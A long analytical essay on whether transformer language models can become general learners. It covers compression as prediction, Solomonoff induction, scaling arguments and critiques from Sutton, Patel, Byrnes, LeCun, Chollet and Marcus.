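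Any compressor can in principle serve as a predictor, since a continuation that compresses well counts as likely, but this works less well than using a predictor as a compressor. Delétang and colleagues got mostly noise when they used gzip to complete pictures. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) addresses this gap between theory and practice, and proves that good language models are equivalent to good compressors of a specific, "monotone" kind. The argument for general learners requires only that predictors can be used as compressors, which isn't in doubt.

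Delétang and colleagues also tested how well a model compresses data unlike its training data. They gave Chinchilla, a text-trained Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, greyscale photographs and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. It shrank the text to 8.3 percent of its original size, the photographs to 48.0 percent and the speech to 21.0 percent. (These figures come from the detailed results; the abstract gives 43.4 percent for photographs and 16.4 percent for speech.) PNG, an image format, shrank the photographs to 58.5 percent, and FLAC, an audio format, shrank the speech to 30.3 percent. Random data did not shrink, as expected.

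Since Chinchilla's weights were frozen, it presumably learned the regularities of photographs from each piece as it processed that piece. A transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the photographs when used to compress them. Chinchilla's size or its broader training data made it adaptable, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

The comparison leaves out the model's weights, which the receiver also needs. They take up about 140 gigabytes, so including them makes the compressed version of a gigabyte about 140 times as large as the original. Their size would matter less for a hundred terabytes of data, and the sender could instead send the training program and let the receiver repeat the training. Even so, the 8.3 percent is not evidence that the model holds a short description of English.

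### Compression and rules

In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that to predict the next token well enough, a model has to understand whatever produced it. Text comes from people, who have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would have to work these out. He thought such a model might even surpass people, because one could ask it what a person with far greater insight would do. He said the model would extrapolate that insight from the data of ordinary people.

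A simpler example shows why the idea is plausible. Suppose the training text contains many sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 412 + 365 = 777. A model that uses only the frequency of each answer needs about 10.5 bits per answer, while a model that can add needs almost none. A model could match that by storing all 810,000 sums, but the table would be useless for four-digit numbers, of which there are 81 million pairs. The more varied the sums, the more it helps to learn a method of addition. Training still doesn't fully push a model towards the rule, because the loss doesn't penalize model size, and a network with a trillion weights can store many tables.

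*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, contrasts Kepler, who compressed records of the planets' motions into a few laws, with a stenographer, whose shorthand also compresses but only by abbreviating. A defender could reply that shorthand saves only a modest fraction, so only something like Kepler's method can reach the lowest code lengths. That seems right for planets, but nobody knows how much of a model's progress on text comes from finding laws and how much from abbreviation.

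Some evidence links compression to ability. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) cites measurements by Huang and colleagues in which language models' scores on tests of ability rose almost in a straight line as their compression improved. Models that compress better also tend to be larger and to have had more training, so this doesn't establish that better compression causes the higher scores.

### Many sources at once

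There is reason to expect a model that finds rules in training to also learn new ones from the context, rather than only having a large stock of them. Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin tosses. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, and half from a coin that lands heads 10 percent of the time. At the start of a new sequence, the best prediction for heads is 0.5. After one head, the odds are nine to one that the sequence comes from the first coin, so the best prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a second head, it is 0.89. To minimize its loss, the network has to adjust its predictions in the same way as it reads the sequence, even though its weights stay fixed.

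Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give the general form. If training sequences come from many sources ν (nu), the predictor with the lowest possible loss is the mixture

$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{\nu}w_{\nu}(x_{<t})\,\nu(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is everything so far, $\nu(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is what source ν would predict next, and $w_\nu(x_{<t})$ is the probability, given the sequence so far, that ν is the source. This is Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Researchers call training of this kind meta-learning. With thousands of sources in place of two coins, the same objective rewards a network for telling them all apart from a little context. Experiments on regression problems have since examined how closely transformers follow such a rule.

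### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described in 1964 what happens if the sources include every rule that a computer could follow. His predictor considers all programs and gives each one a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. The probability that a sequence begins with *x* is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

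Here *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program, ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits, and *x\** means any output that starts with *x*. To predict the next symbol, we compare the programs that have predicted every symbol correctly so far. If a 10-bit program that continues with 1 and a 13-bit program that continues with 0 were the only two left, the first would have eight times the weight, so the probability of a 1 would be 8/9.

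Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, describe the consequence. If the shortest program that produces the data is *N* bits long, the predictor makes fewer than *N* mistakes and then none ever again. The reason is simple. It always bets on the symbol with more weight behind it, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the weight that is left. The correct program never loses its share of 2⁻ᴺ, and after *N* mistakes there would be no room for anything else. For sources that involve chance, Solomonoff proved a similar bound:

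$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a}\big(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right]\le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

The left side adds up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each symbol *a* over an infinite sequence. μ is the true source and *K*(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, as in Legg and Hutter's measure. If the source has a 1,000-bit program, the total can't exceed 693, so the average over the first million symbols is less than 0.0007 per symbol.

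So a single learner with no prior knowledge of its subject can learn every pattern a computer can generate, with a limit on its errors that depends only on how complex the pattern is. This may be the best description of a general learner, but nobody can build one like it because it would need unlimited computation. It would have to run infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to find out which of them will ever produce the next symbol.

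*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports a stronger objection by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties. For any computable predictor, someone can write a program that runs it at every step and outputs whichever symbol it rated less likely. The predictor will get every symbol wrong, though the program is barely longer than the predictor itself. This applies to every transformer, so none can be guaranteed to predict well in all environments. However, ordinary environments, such as an insurance office, are unlikely to be designed to defeat the model.

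*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's predictor. Part of its proof is that the approximation never gives a sequence more probability than the ideal predictor does, because it sums over only some of the programs that the ideal predictor includes. This bound does not show how close the two are.

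### Experiments with real networks

*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether a network trained on language had learned operations useful for anything else. Lu and colleagues froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They retrained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and some scaling factors, about 0.1 percent of the weights, and tested the network on seven tasks unrelated to language. They compared it with a network given the same treatment but with random frozen weights, and with transformers trained in full on each task.

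| Task (percent correct) | Frozen, trained on language | Frozen, random weights | Trained in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a masked string of bits | 100 | 75.8 | 100 |
| Compare two strings bit by bit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Evaluate nested list operations | 38.4 | 34.3 | 38 |
| Recognize handwritten digits | 98.0 | 91.7 | 99.1 |
| Classify small colour photographs | 68.2 | 61.7 | 70.3 |
| Classify photographs one grey pixel at a time | 38.6 | 36.1 | 42 |
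| Predict how a protein folds | 12.7 | 9.3 | 9 |

Training on language helped on six of the seven tasks. But the random network did almost as well on several, so the architecture and the retrained layers must account for much of the success. The fully trained networks were also a weak baseline, because large transformers were hard to train on such small data sets and some comparisons used versions with only three layers. The results support the idea that some of what a network learns from text is useful elsewhere, which is a more modest claim than the one in the title.

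Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks towards Solomonoff's ideal directly. They generated random programs in a tiny language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs, which came to about 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. Larger networks predicted better. The largest transformer also matched the best possible predictor in a separate test on a simpler family of data sources, for which that predictor is known.

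Transformers trained on the random programs also did somewhat better than chance on 15 unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed, while an older recurrent design did better in at least one of the tests. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee their networks share the ideal predictor's universality. Their convergence proof assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training will find it, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

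Later experiments tested models on real data. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random characters through recurrent networks with random weights and trained a transformer on the output. Before seeing any natural data, the transformer predicted several kinds of unfamiliar sequence better than chance, and larger versions did better. This pre-training also made later training on real data faster. Like Goldblum and colleagues, Bloem avoids the no-free-lunch theorem by assuming that the data come from some computation combined with randomness.

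Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, let the training material adapt to the learner. One transformer writes programs, and a second learns to predict their outputs. At first Cowsik and colleagues considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by inserting random bytes. So they reward a program when learning from its output would move the second network's weights in line with its recent progress. As computation increased, the learner's loss on real text, images, speech and music fell along a smooth curve of the form

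$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is the amount of computation, *E* is the level at which the curve would flatten out, and *A* and α are constants fitted to the data. Neither network had trained on any of this material, though Cowsik and colleagues did use some text and DNA data to choose settings. The learner also became able to pick up tasks from examples in its context. Given additions to complete, it began by guessing common bytes, then copied earlier ones, and got the lower half of each answer right after about four examples and the upper half after about eight.

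Programs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, much as in Grau-Moya's experiment, led to far slower progress than those from the self-taught generator. The only recognizable mathematical sequences among 164 million random programs were arithmetic ones such as 1, 3, 5, 7, while the self-taught generator had found Fibonacci numbers by round 512. A real learner evidently depends heavily on which patterns it sees, even when they are drawn from a space that contains every computable pattern. Training on artificial grammars still worked better than self-play for text and code, though worse for images and sound. Facts about a particular world, such as an insurer's rules, have to come from that world, so self-play cannot teach them. All of these models had fewer than 25 million weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than the leading models, so it is unknown whether the curve continues at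 larger scales.

### The trouble with guarantees in the limit

The main objection to the whole line of argument is that a theorem about unlimited data and computation may be no help with a finite model. Li and Teng have made this precise. Let η (eta) be the number of bits by which a model's expected loss on a whole sequence exceeds that of the ideal mixture. The total squared error in an environment μ can then be as large as a constant times

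$$K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

The first term is the ideal's error, and the second is the error added by falling slightly short of the ideal. This second term doubles with each additional bit of complexity.

The proof builds a predictor that matches the ideal predictor except after one particular opening, which has, say, a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in training. After that opening, it guesses at random for the next million symbols. This adds at most 0.001 bits to the expected loss, which no developer would notice. But in an environment where every sequence starts with that opening, the model is useless for the next million symbols.

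However, the excess error is only of order η when averaged over environments in their training proportions. A model can therefore do very well on broad benchmarks and fail badly in some rare setting, and neither result is much evidence about the other. For cases in between, Li and Teng show that if no environment is more than *C* times as common in use as in training, the average error is at most of order log *C* + *C*η. With η at 0.001, this expression is roughly 10 + 1 when *C* is a thousand and 20 + 1,000 when *C* is a million. This is an argument for additional training on rare but important material.

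For real models η is surely much larger than 0.001. A model that falls short of the ideal by 0.01 bits per token would be 100 bits short over a document of 10,000 tokens. The worst-case bound then guarantees almost nothing, while the average-case bound still keeps the error per token small. So the mathematics gives some reason to expect competence on material like the training data, but very little reason to expect it on the unwritten oddities of one claims office.

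### The scaling hypothesis

People who expect transformers to become general learners mostly rely on the models' record of improvement. The scaling hypothesis, which many people adopted after GPT-3 in 2020, holds that simple networks and simple learning methods are enough for general intelligence if they get enough varied experience and computation. Small models trained on small data sets learn superficial patterns. According to the hypothesis, when data sets are larger and harder, a network has no easier way to reduce its loss than to learn properly.

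Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in *Dario Amodei* (February 2026) that he still believes "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he wrote down in 2017. Under this hypothesis, clever techniques matter little compared with the amount of computation, the quantity, quality and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep training numerically stable. Of these factors, he saw the importance of breadth most clearly at first hand. GPT-1 was trained largely on fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, whereas GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, began to generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model would continue it by doing a rough linear regression, though nobody had taught it to.

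Amodei answers the worry about finite models by arguing that the scaling curves have continued. Pretraining still brings gains, and reinforcement learning now follows a similar pattern: scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. This is good evidence that progress won't suddenly stop, but each equal gain requires far more training than the last. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours of training adds ten points, the next ten points take 90,000 more hours. OpenAI's record, with its long plateau in pretraining loss, also looks less smooth than the hypothesis suggests. And a trend in average scores, like the average-case theorem, doesn't rule out failures in rare settings.

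Amodei concedes that there is "a genuine puzzle" about how much data the models need. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 150 million by the age of 20, while pretraining uses trillions of tokens. He attributes the gap to the fact that a network starts from random weights, while a brain starts with structure that evolution gave it. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If he is right, it is unfair to compare pretraining with a childhood. Even so, a user of the finished model cares mainly about how much more data it needs to learn the job, and Amodei thinks models already learn very well within a long context.

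Patel asked Amodei why, if models can learn on the fly, companies pay for training environments that teach them to use particular office programs. Amodei replied that the aim is for models to generalize, as it was with web text, and that no one is trying to cover every skill. He put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent. Part of his remaining doubt is about work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

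### Learning as time saved

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, share much of this optimism but think the usual curves measure the wrong thing. They consider tasks with a checker, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. One can always solve these by trying every possible answer, so in principle perfect accuracy requires no learning, but learning can save time.

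The computer scientist Leonid Levin showed in the 1970s that a single general method can solve any such task almost as well as the best specialized method, *A*, apart from a constant factor:

$$T_U\le 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A$$

$T_U$ and $T_A$ are the times that the general and the specialized method take, and ℓ(*A*) is the length of *A*'s description in bits. If *A* takes one second and has a 60-bit description, the general method may need 37 billion years. But if the solver has learned a vocabulary from earlier tasks and can use it to describe *A* in only 20 bits, the time falls to 12 days, and at 5 bits it falls to 32 seconds.

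Achille and Soatto prove that the largest possible speed-up from training data *D* on a task with solution *h* satisfies

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up})=I(h:D)$$

where *I*(*h* : *D*) is the number of bits that the solution and the data have in common. Ten more shared bits make the solver about a thousand times faster. This gives a precise sense in which a system trained on enough varied problems could become a general learner, even for tasks it has never seen. The speed-up also has a ceiling, which is the complexity of whatever process generated the data. Training can keep paying off only if that process is, for practical purposes, inexhaustibly complex. Achille and Soatto assume that human writing is, in line with a conjecture known as Hilberg's law.

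The same reasoning seems to contradict the experiments of Bloem and of Cowsik and colleagues, because it implies that data from random programs should teach a solver nothing, since a very short description covers the whole process. The conflict probably arises because Kolmogorov complexity ignores a program's running time. Cowsik and colleagues note that an agent with unlimited computation could work out every useful pattern when it needed it, but a real network benefits from having found the common ones beforehand.

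The warning about scale follows from the same theory. As computation grows, a system has less need to learn, because it can find more answers by brute force. Achille and Soatto call the extreme case a "savant". Two systems might both solve 95 percent of a set of problems, one after ten attempts at each and the other after ten million, and get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. Achille and Soatto propose measuring success per unit of time or computation instead. They also show that repeatedly sampling complete attempts until one works can be very inefficient. A better solver pursues several approaches at once and divides its time among them, which requires a search procedure around the model.

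All this assumes that a program exists to check the answers. An insurer, for example, has no program that can decide whether a suspicious claim is fraudulent, so a model reviewing claims would have to learn both what counts as a right answer and how to find one quickly. Achille and Soatto do not solve this combined problem.

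## The case that generality needs more than scale

Some critics of scaling think a general learner would have to keep learning from outcomes for as long as it works. If it assessed insurance claims, for example, it would have to learn from the investigations and court rulings that often later establish whether a suspicious claim was fraudulent. Others think it would need a model of the physical world, or a way to build exact rules and programs. Most of these additions would still allow the system to include a transformer.

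### Sutton on goals and consequences

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, thinks language models begin with the wrong kind of learning. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Someone with a goal can act and learn from the result whether the action was good. A language model in pretraining has no goal of this kind, because its predictions don't change the text it is predicting. It learns what a person would say in a situation rather than what will happen. Its weights are also frozen in use, so if a customer reacts to its letter in a way it would never have predicted, it is just as likely to write the same letter again.

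Sutton even denies that a language model has prior knowledge to build on. He argues that prior knowledge is an early guess about some truth, and that a language model has nothing to check its guesses against.

Sutton overstates the contrast between what people say and what happens. Pretraining data include replies to letters, reports of experiments and the output of computer programs, so pretraining does train a model to predict consequences. But these are the consequences of other people's actions, and the training ends before the model is deployed.

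Sutton would build an agent with four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a sense of the present situation, a model of what each action will lead to, and a value function that estimates how well things are going. The value function can learn by a method called temporal difference learning, which Sutton helped to develop:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,]$$

*V*(*s*) is the long-term reward the agent expects from situation *s*, *s′* is the next situation, and *r* is any reward received on the way there. γ (gamma) discounts later rewards, and α (alpha) scales each update. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a piece, and estimates its chance at 0.7 in the new position. With α at 0.1 and no discount, the estimate for the earlier position rises from 0.50 to 0.52, and the program also becomes more likely to repeat the moves that led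 to the capture. This learning happens long before the game ends, whereas DeepSeek's method is applied only after the final answer and gives every token in the solution the same credit. Sutton thinks temporal difference learning can in principle work even for a start-up founder whose reward is ten years away.

Patel asked why researchers couldn't start with a language model and add reinforcement learning. Such models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of each step follow from known rules, whereas an agent in the world has to discover the consequences of its actions. He also cited his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which observes that methods relying on human knowledge have repeatedly lost to methods that use more computation. He conceded that researchers could in principle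 start with human knowledge and then scale up, but said that in practice they get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

Patel's argument is stronger in this exchange. A network with random weights would almost never solve an Olympiad problem, so reinforcement learning would have almost no successes to strengthen.

Silver and Sutton (2025) are more accommodating in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. They want agents that live in one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, act on the world directly, and plan by predicting the results of their actions. Rewards should come from measured outcomes, because a human rater who judges a plan in advance can't reward ideas they don't appreciate. They point out that an agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained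 physical events by spirits, and that only experiments could have corrected it. Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

Measured outcomes can also be misleading rewards. An insurer that rewarded its model for low payouts would train it to reject valid claims. Silver and Sutton suggest using users' reports of satisfaction to adjust the reward over time, but in the insurer's case that would help only if the reports included customers whose claims were rejected.

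Silver and Sutton think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is a strong enough foundation for all this. Their definition of learning by trial and error includes adapting within the context, so a transformer that acts, sees the result and does better next time already qualifies, though only until its context ends. Developers have since supplied much of the rest, with reinforcement learning on checkable answers and models that can operate a computer. The largest remaining gap is that the weights stop changing at release.

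Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to close it. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), they defend what they call the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents, and two equally complex systems can't fully model each other. Nobody can therefore give an agent all the knowledge it needs beforehand, and it has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

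Sutton and Javed apply the same argument to synthetic data, which many companies now use for training. In Javed's example, experts would first have to work out what data would teach a drone to navigate by echoes, as a bat does. A drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need those experts. When the interviewer mentioned self-driving cars trained largely in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it. Self-play, as in the experiment by Cowsik and colleagues, partly avoids the need for experts, but it can't reveal how a particular motor wears out.

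By 2026 Sutton sounded less hostile to language models. He called them an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence, and said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed accepts pretraining as long as the network can keep learning afterwards. He would train a new foundation model rather than convert an existing one, and the plan doesn't rule out a transformer. The training algorithms would also learn how quickly each weight should change, which Sutton expects to solve catastrophic forgetting.

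The big world hypothesis is a good reason to think that an agent must learn something while it is being used. It doesn't settle whether what the agent learns has to be stored in its weights or could be stored in notes that a harness keeps.

### Patel on learning a job

Patel's own argument is more practical. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) describes months of trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, which should suit the models well, but Patel rated their performance five out of ten. A human assistant who began at that level would improve with feedback, whereas the models started each session with the same abilities, and rewriting their instructions helped only a little.

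A second essay, Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, turns this into a dilemma about the training environments he later raised with Amodei. It argues that teaching models particular office programs in advance is mostly pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. Patel uses "AGI" to mean a system that could fully automate about 95 percent of office jobs.

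In the essay, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem that a network could easily learn. Patel answers that the biologist does many such small tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day, and that nobody will build a training program for each. Human workers are valuable because they can pick up these tasks from a few words of explanation.

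Patel would add a way for models to learn from ordinary feedback and their own experience, and he accepts a language model as the base. He expects gradual progress, as with in-context learning, ending with many specialized copies that feed what they learn back into a shared model. In December 2025 he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years, but he shortened that estimate in 2026.

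The dilemma is less strict than it looks, because teaching a skill once, in training, can take less work than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers. Mowshowitz describes a similar benefit for users in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, where he says that once he has worked out how to get an AI to do something, the problem stays solved.

A reader of the December essay made a more interesting reply by treating a whole company of AI agents as the learner. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as many cases as a person to learn a skill. If 10,000 copies collect cases at the same time, the group finishes in a tenth of the time one person would take. This works well for tasks that come up everywhere. But if a claims office sees only 20 cases of some local fraud in a year, extra copies have nothing more to learn from. The reader gave the example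 of winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars.

### Sutskever on generalization

Sutskever agrees that learning on the job is important but thinks models have a more basic problem. He told Patel in November 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when asked to fix that one, it brings back the first. This is surprising in a system that scores so well on difficult tests, and Sutskever suspects that developers choose training tasks with those tests in mind.

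He compares the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because the first may have learned little except how to win competitions. A model's training resembles the first student's, with even more practice problems.

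Amodei argues that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever thinks this may explain sight and movement. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is already so good. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently and reliably, though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever infers that people have a better method of learning.

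That inference overlooks the possibility that evolution produced general abilities, such as planning or handling symbols, that happen to be useful for mathematics. In that case, a long period of pretraining might produce them too. Progress since the interview is relevant to only part of Sutskever's complaint. Fable 5.2's days-long engineering work would be hard for a model that kept restoring its old bugs. But the improvement may have come from much more training, and his main point is about how much training models need.

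He is vague about the remedy. He says a value function would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that anything it achieves can also be achieved more slowly without one. He believes there is some further principle of learning, but declined to describe it for competitive reasons, so we can't tell whether his solution would keep the transformer.

### Byrnes on imitating a learner

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) that a model can't acquire people's ability to keep learning throughout their lives just by imitating them, however well it does so.

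Byrnes imagines a network that learns to play the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting with random moves and improving over a million updates to its weights. Developers train a transformer on a record of the whole process to predict each move, then freeze its weights and let it play. To keep imitating the other network, the transformer would have to reproduce the effects of that network's weight updates while its own weights stayed fixed. Solomonoff's ideal predictor could do this, because the programs it predicts with include the learning algorithm. Byrnes doubts that any trained transformer could. It might imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, without being able to imitate the month of study.

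Byrnes proposes training a language model on data stripped of all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices), then putting several textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that the model would fail on questions that go beyond the books. Nearly every sentence in them explains one unfamiliar idea in terms of another, and the model's weights stay the same from the first token to the thousandth. A human student would also find the first page unintelligible, but her brain would change as she read.

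The best reply in the discussion below the post is that the model can write notes. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation for its own use. That text goes back in at the first layer, so later steps have less to work out. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations well. Byrnes answers that the notes are only a longer textbook, which the model must still make sense of afresh for every new token. The two sides disagree about how much a good explanation can achieve with fixed weights, and neither has run an experiment to test it.

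In March 2026, Byrnes also cited mathematicians' impression that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. Models have since helped to prove major results, so that impression needs updating. A new proof doesn't always require a new concept, but it shows that a model can go well beyond what is stated in its training data.

The argument applies most directly to models that have only learned by imitation, and Byrnes acknowledged that he had moved between this claim and broader ones. He expects real continual learning to require an algorithm that changes the network's weights. That network could be a transformer, but Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could develop new concepts and train them into their own weights.

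### LeCun on world models and planning

LeCun's objection concerns what a model predicts. In Paris in September 2026, he said that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he had made the same case in July.

LeCun's argument begins with an estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the optic nerves carrying some two million bytes a second to the brain. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. Most of what the child learns from seeing, such as how a cup behaves near the edge of a table, is too obvious for anyone to write down. The comparison exaggerates the value of vision, since successive moments look nearly identical and most of the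 bytes are redundant. People who are blind from birth also develop normal intelligence with far less visual data, though they have touch, hearing and the ability to act.

Training a model to predict video directly has its own problem. No one can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a model that tries will waste effort on details that don't matter. LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each scene into a list of numbers, and a predictor works only with those lists:

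$$\text{loss}=\lVert\,\text{Pred}(\text{Enc}(x),a)-\text{Enc}(y)\,\rVert^2$$

Here *x* is the present scene, *a* is an action and *y* is the scene that follows. If the action pushes a cup off a table, the encoder can keep the cup's position and discard the pattern of reflections on its surface. But the encoder could also give every scene the same list of numbers. The loss would then be zero, but the system would be useless, so training must also include a way to keep the lists different.

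With such a model, an agent can plan by predicting where various sequences of actions would lead and picking one that ends close to its goal. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen before, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Such planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks, though. V-JEPA 2 is itself built from transformers, so LeCun could get the different training objective and the planner he is asking for without changing the architecture.

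Sutton likewise says that the field lacks systems that learn a model of the world and then plan with it. He thinks an agent should learn that model mainly from its own actions, whereas LeCun relies heavily on observation.

Defenders of language models reply that predicting text well already requires a model of the world, and that developers can also train transformers on images and video. The boundary between the two approaches is also becoming less clear. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the result as video, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). The video lets users compare the model's predictions with what really happens.

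LeCun has another argument, which concerns the way language models write one token after another. Suppose each token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that nothing can bring it back. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If *e* is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time and one of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts, so a model would almost always fail at long tasks.

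The formula is valid, but its assumptions don't describe current models. A reasoning model often writes down a false step, detects the problem and tries another approach. Suppose a model that has gone off course gets back with probability *r* at each token. If $p_t$ is the probability that it is on course after *t* tokens, then

$$p_{t+1}=(1-e)\,p_t+r\,(1-p_t)$$

and $p_t$ settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* still at 0.001 and *r* at 0.05, so that a recovery takes 20 tokens on average, the model is on course 98 percent of the time, however long the task. LeCun's formula is the special case in which *r* is zero.

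Correction works only on errors that the model can detect and undo. If one error in ten escapes detection, the chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an undetected error falls back to 37 percent. Even a detected error may be impossible to undo, such as a payment to a fraudster. Long tasks are therefore more feasible in coding, where a program can run tests after every change, than in work where mistakes stay hidden. In Sutskever's example of the two bugs, correction failed because each repair caused a new error. But a model that works for days may write a million tokens, and without correction it would need to make fewer than one error per 1.4 million tokens to succeed even half the time. The success of such models is good evidence that errors do not simply accumulate.

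### Chollet, Marcus and Goertzel on programs and symbols

Chollet objects that deep learning works by interpolation, meaning it fits a smooth surface to its training examples and estimates new cases from similar ones. This suits tasks such as recognizing faces, where small changes to the input rarely change the answer, but it works poorly for tasks such as identifying prime numbers. The number 7,901 is prime, while 7,899 and 7,903 are not, and looking at nearby numbers would not reveal this. A short program that tries possible divisors can settle the question for this number and any other.

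In Chollet's view, a language model holds a huge collection of program-like patterns that it can retrieve and blend, but a truly unfamiliar task requires a new program built from known parts. The obvious way to find one is to search, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the program's length. With 20 basic operations, there are about ten trillion (20¹⁰) ten-step programs. If a neural network could narrow each step to three plausible operations, only 59,049 (3¹⁰) would remain. Chollet therefore wants neural networks to guide the search, and a transformer could do this.

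Reasoning models have supplied much of what Chollet asked for. When OpenAI presented o3, an early reasoning model, in December 2024, he accepted that it could adapt to new tasks and suggested that it was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language. Models with code tools go further, since they can write a real program, run it and revise it. They still lack a standard way to make a successful program a permanent part of their own abilities, although a harness can save it for later use.

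Since the 1990s, the psychologist Gary Marcus has also argued that thinking depends on rules with variables, such as "the output is the same as the input", which apply to any input. His 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* describes a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers from examples such as 1010 and 0100, all of which end in 0. Given 1111, which most people would copy correctly, the network outputs 1110 because the part responsible for the last digit was never trained to produce a 1.

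Marcus and his colleagues reported in 1999 that seven-month-old babies could learn a pattern such as "ga ti ga" in about two minutes and recognize it in new syllables, such as "wo fe wo". Marcus concluded that the mind has a built-in way to represent variables, and he has long recommended hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols.

Marcus's example of the binary numbers is a weaker objection to transformers than to the networks of the 1990s. A transformer uses the same attention matrices at every position, so an operation that copies the digit at one position can also copy the digit at another. A transformer can also write code that uses an explicit variable and have a computer run it. This is a hybrid system of the kind Marcus wanted, and he has claimed it as support for his view. He has a point if the question is whether a network alone is enough, but his argument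 is a poor reason to doubt the products, which include code tools.

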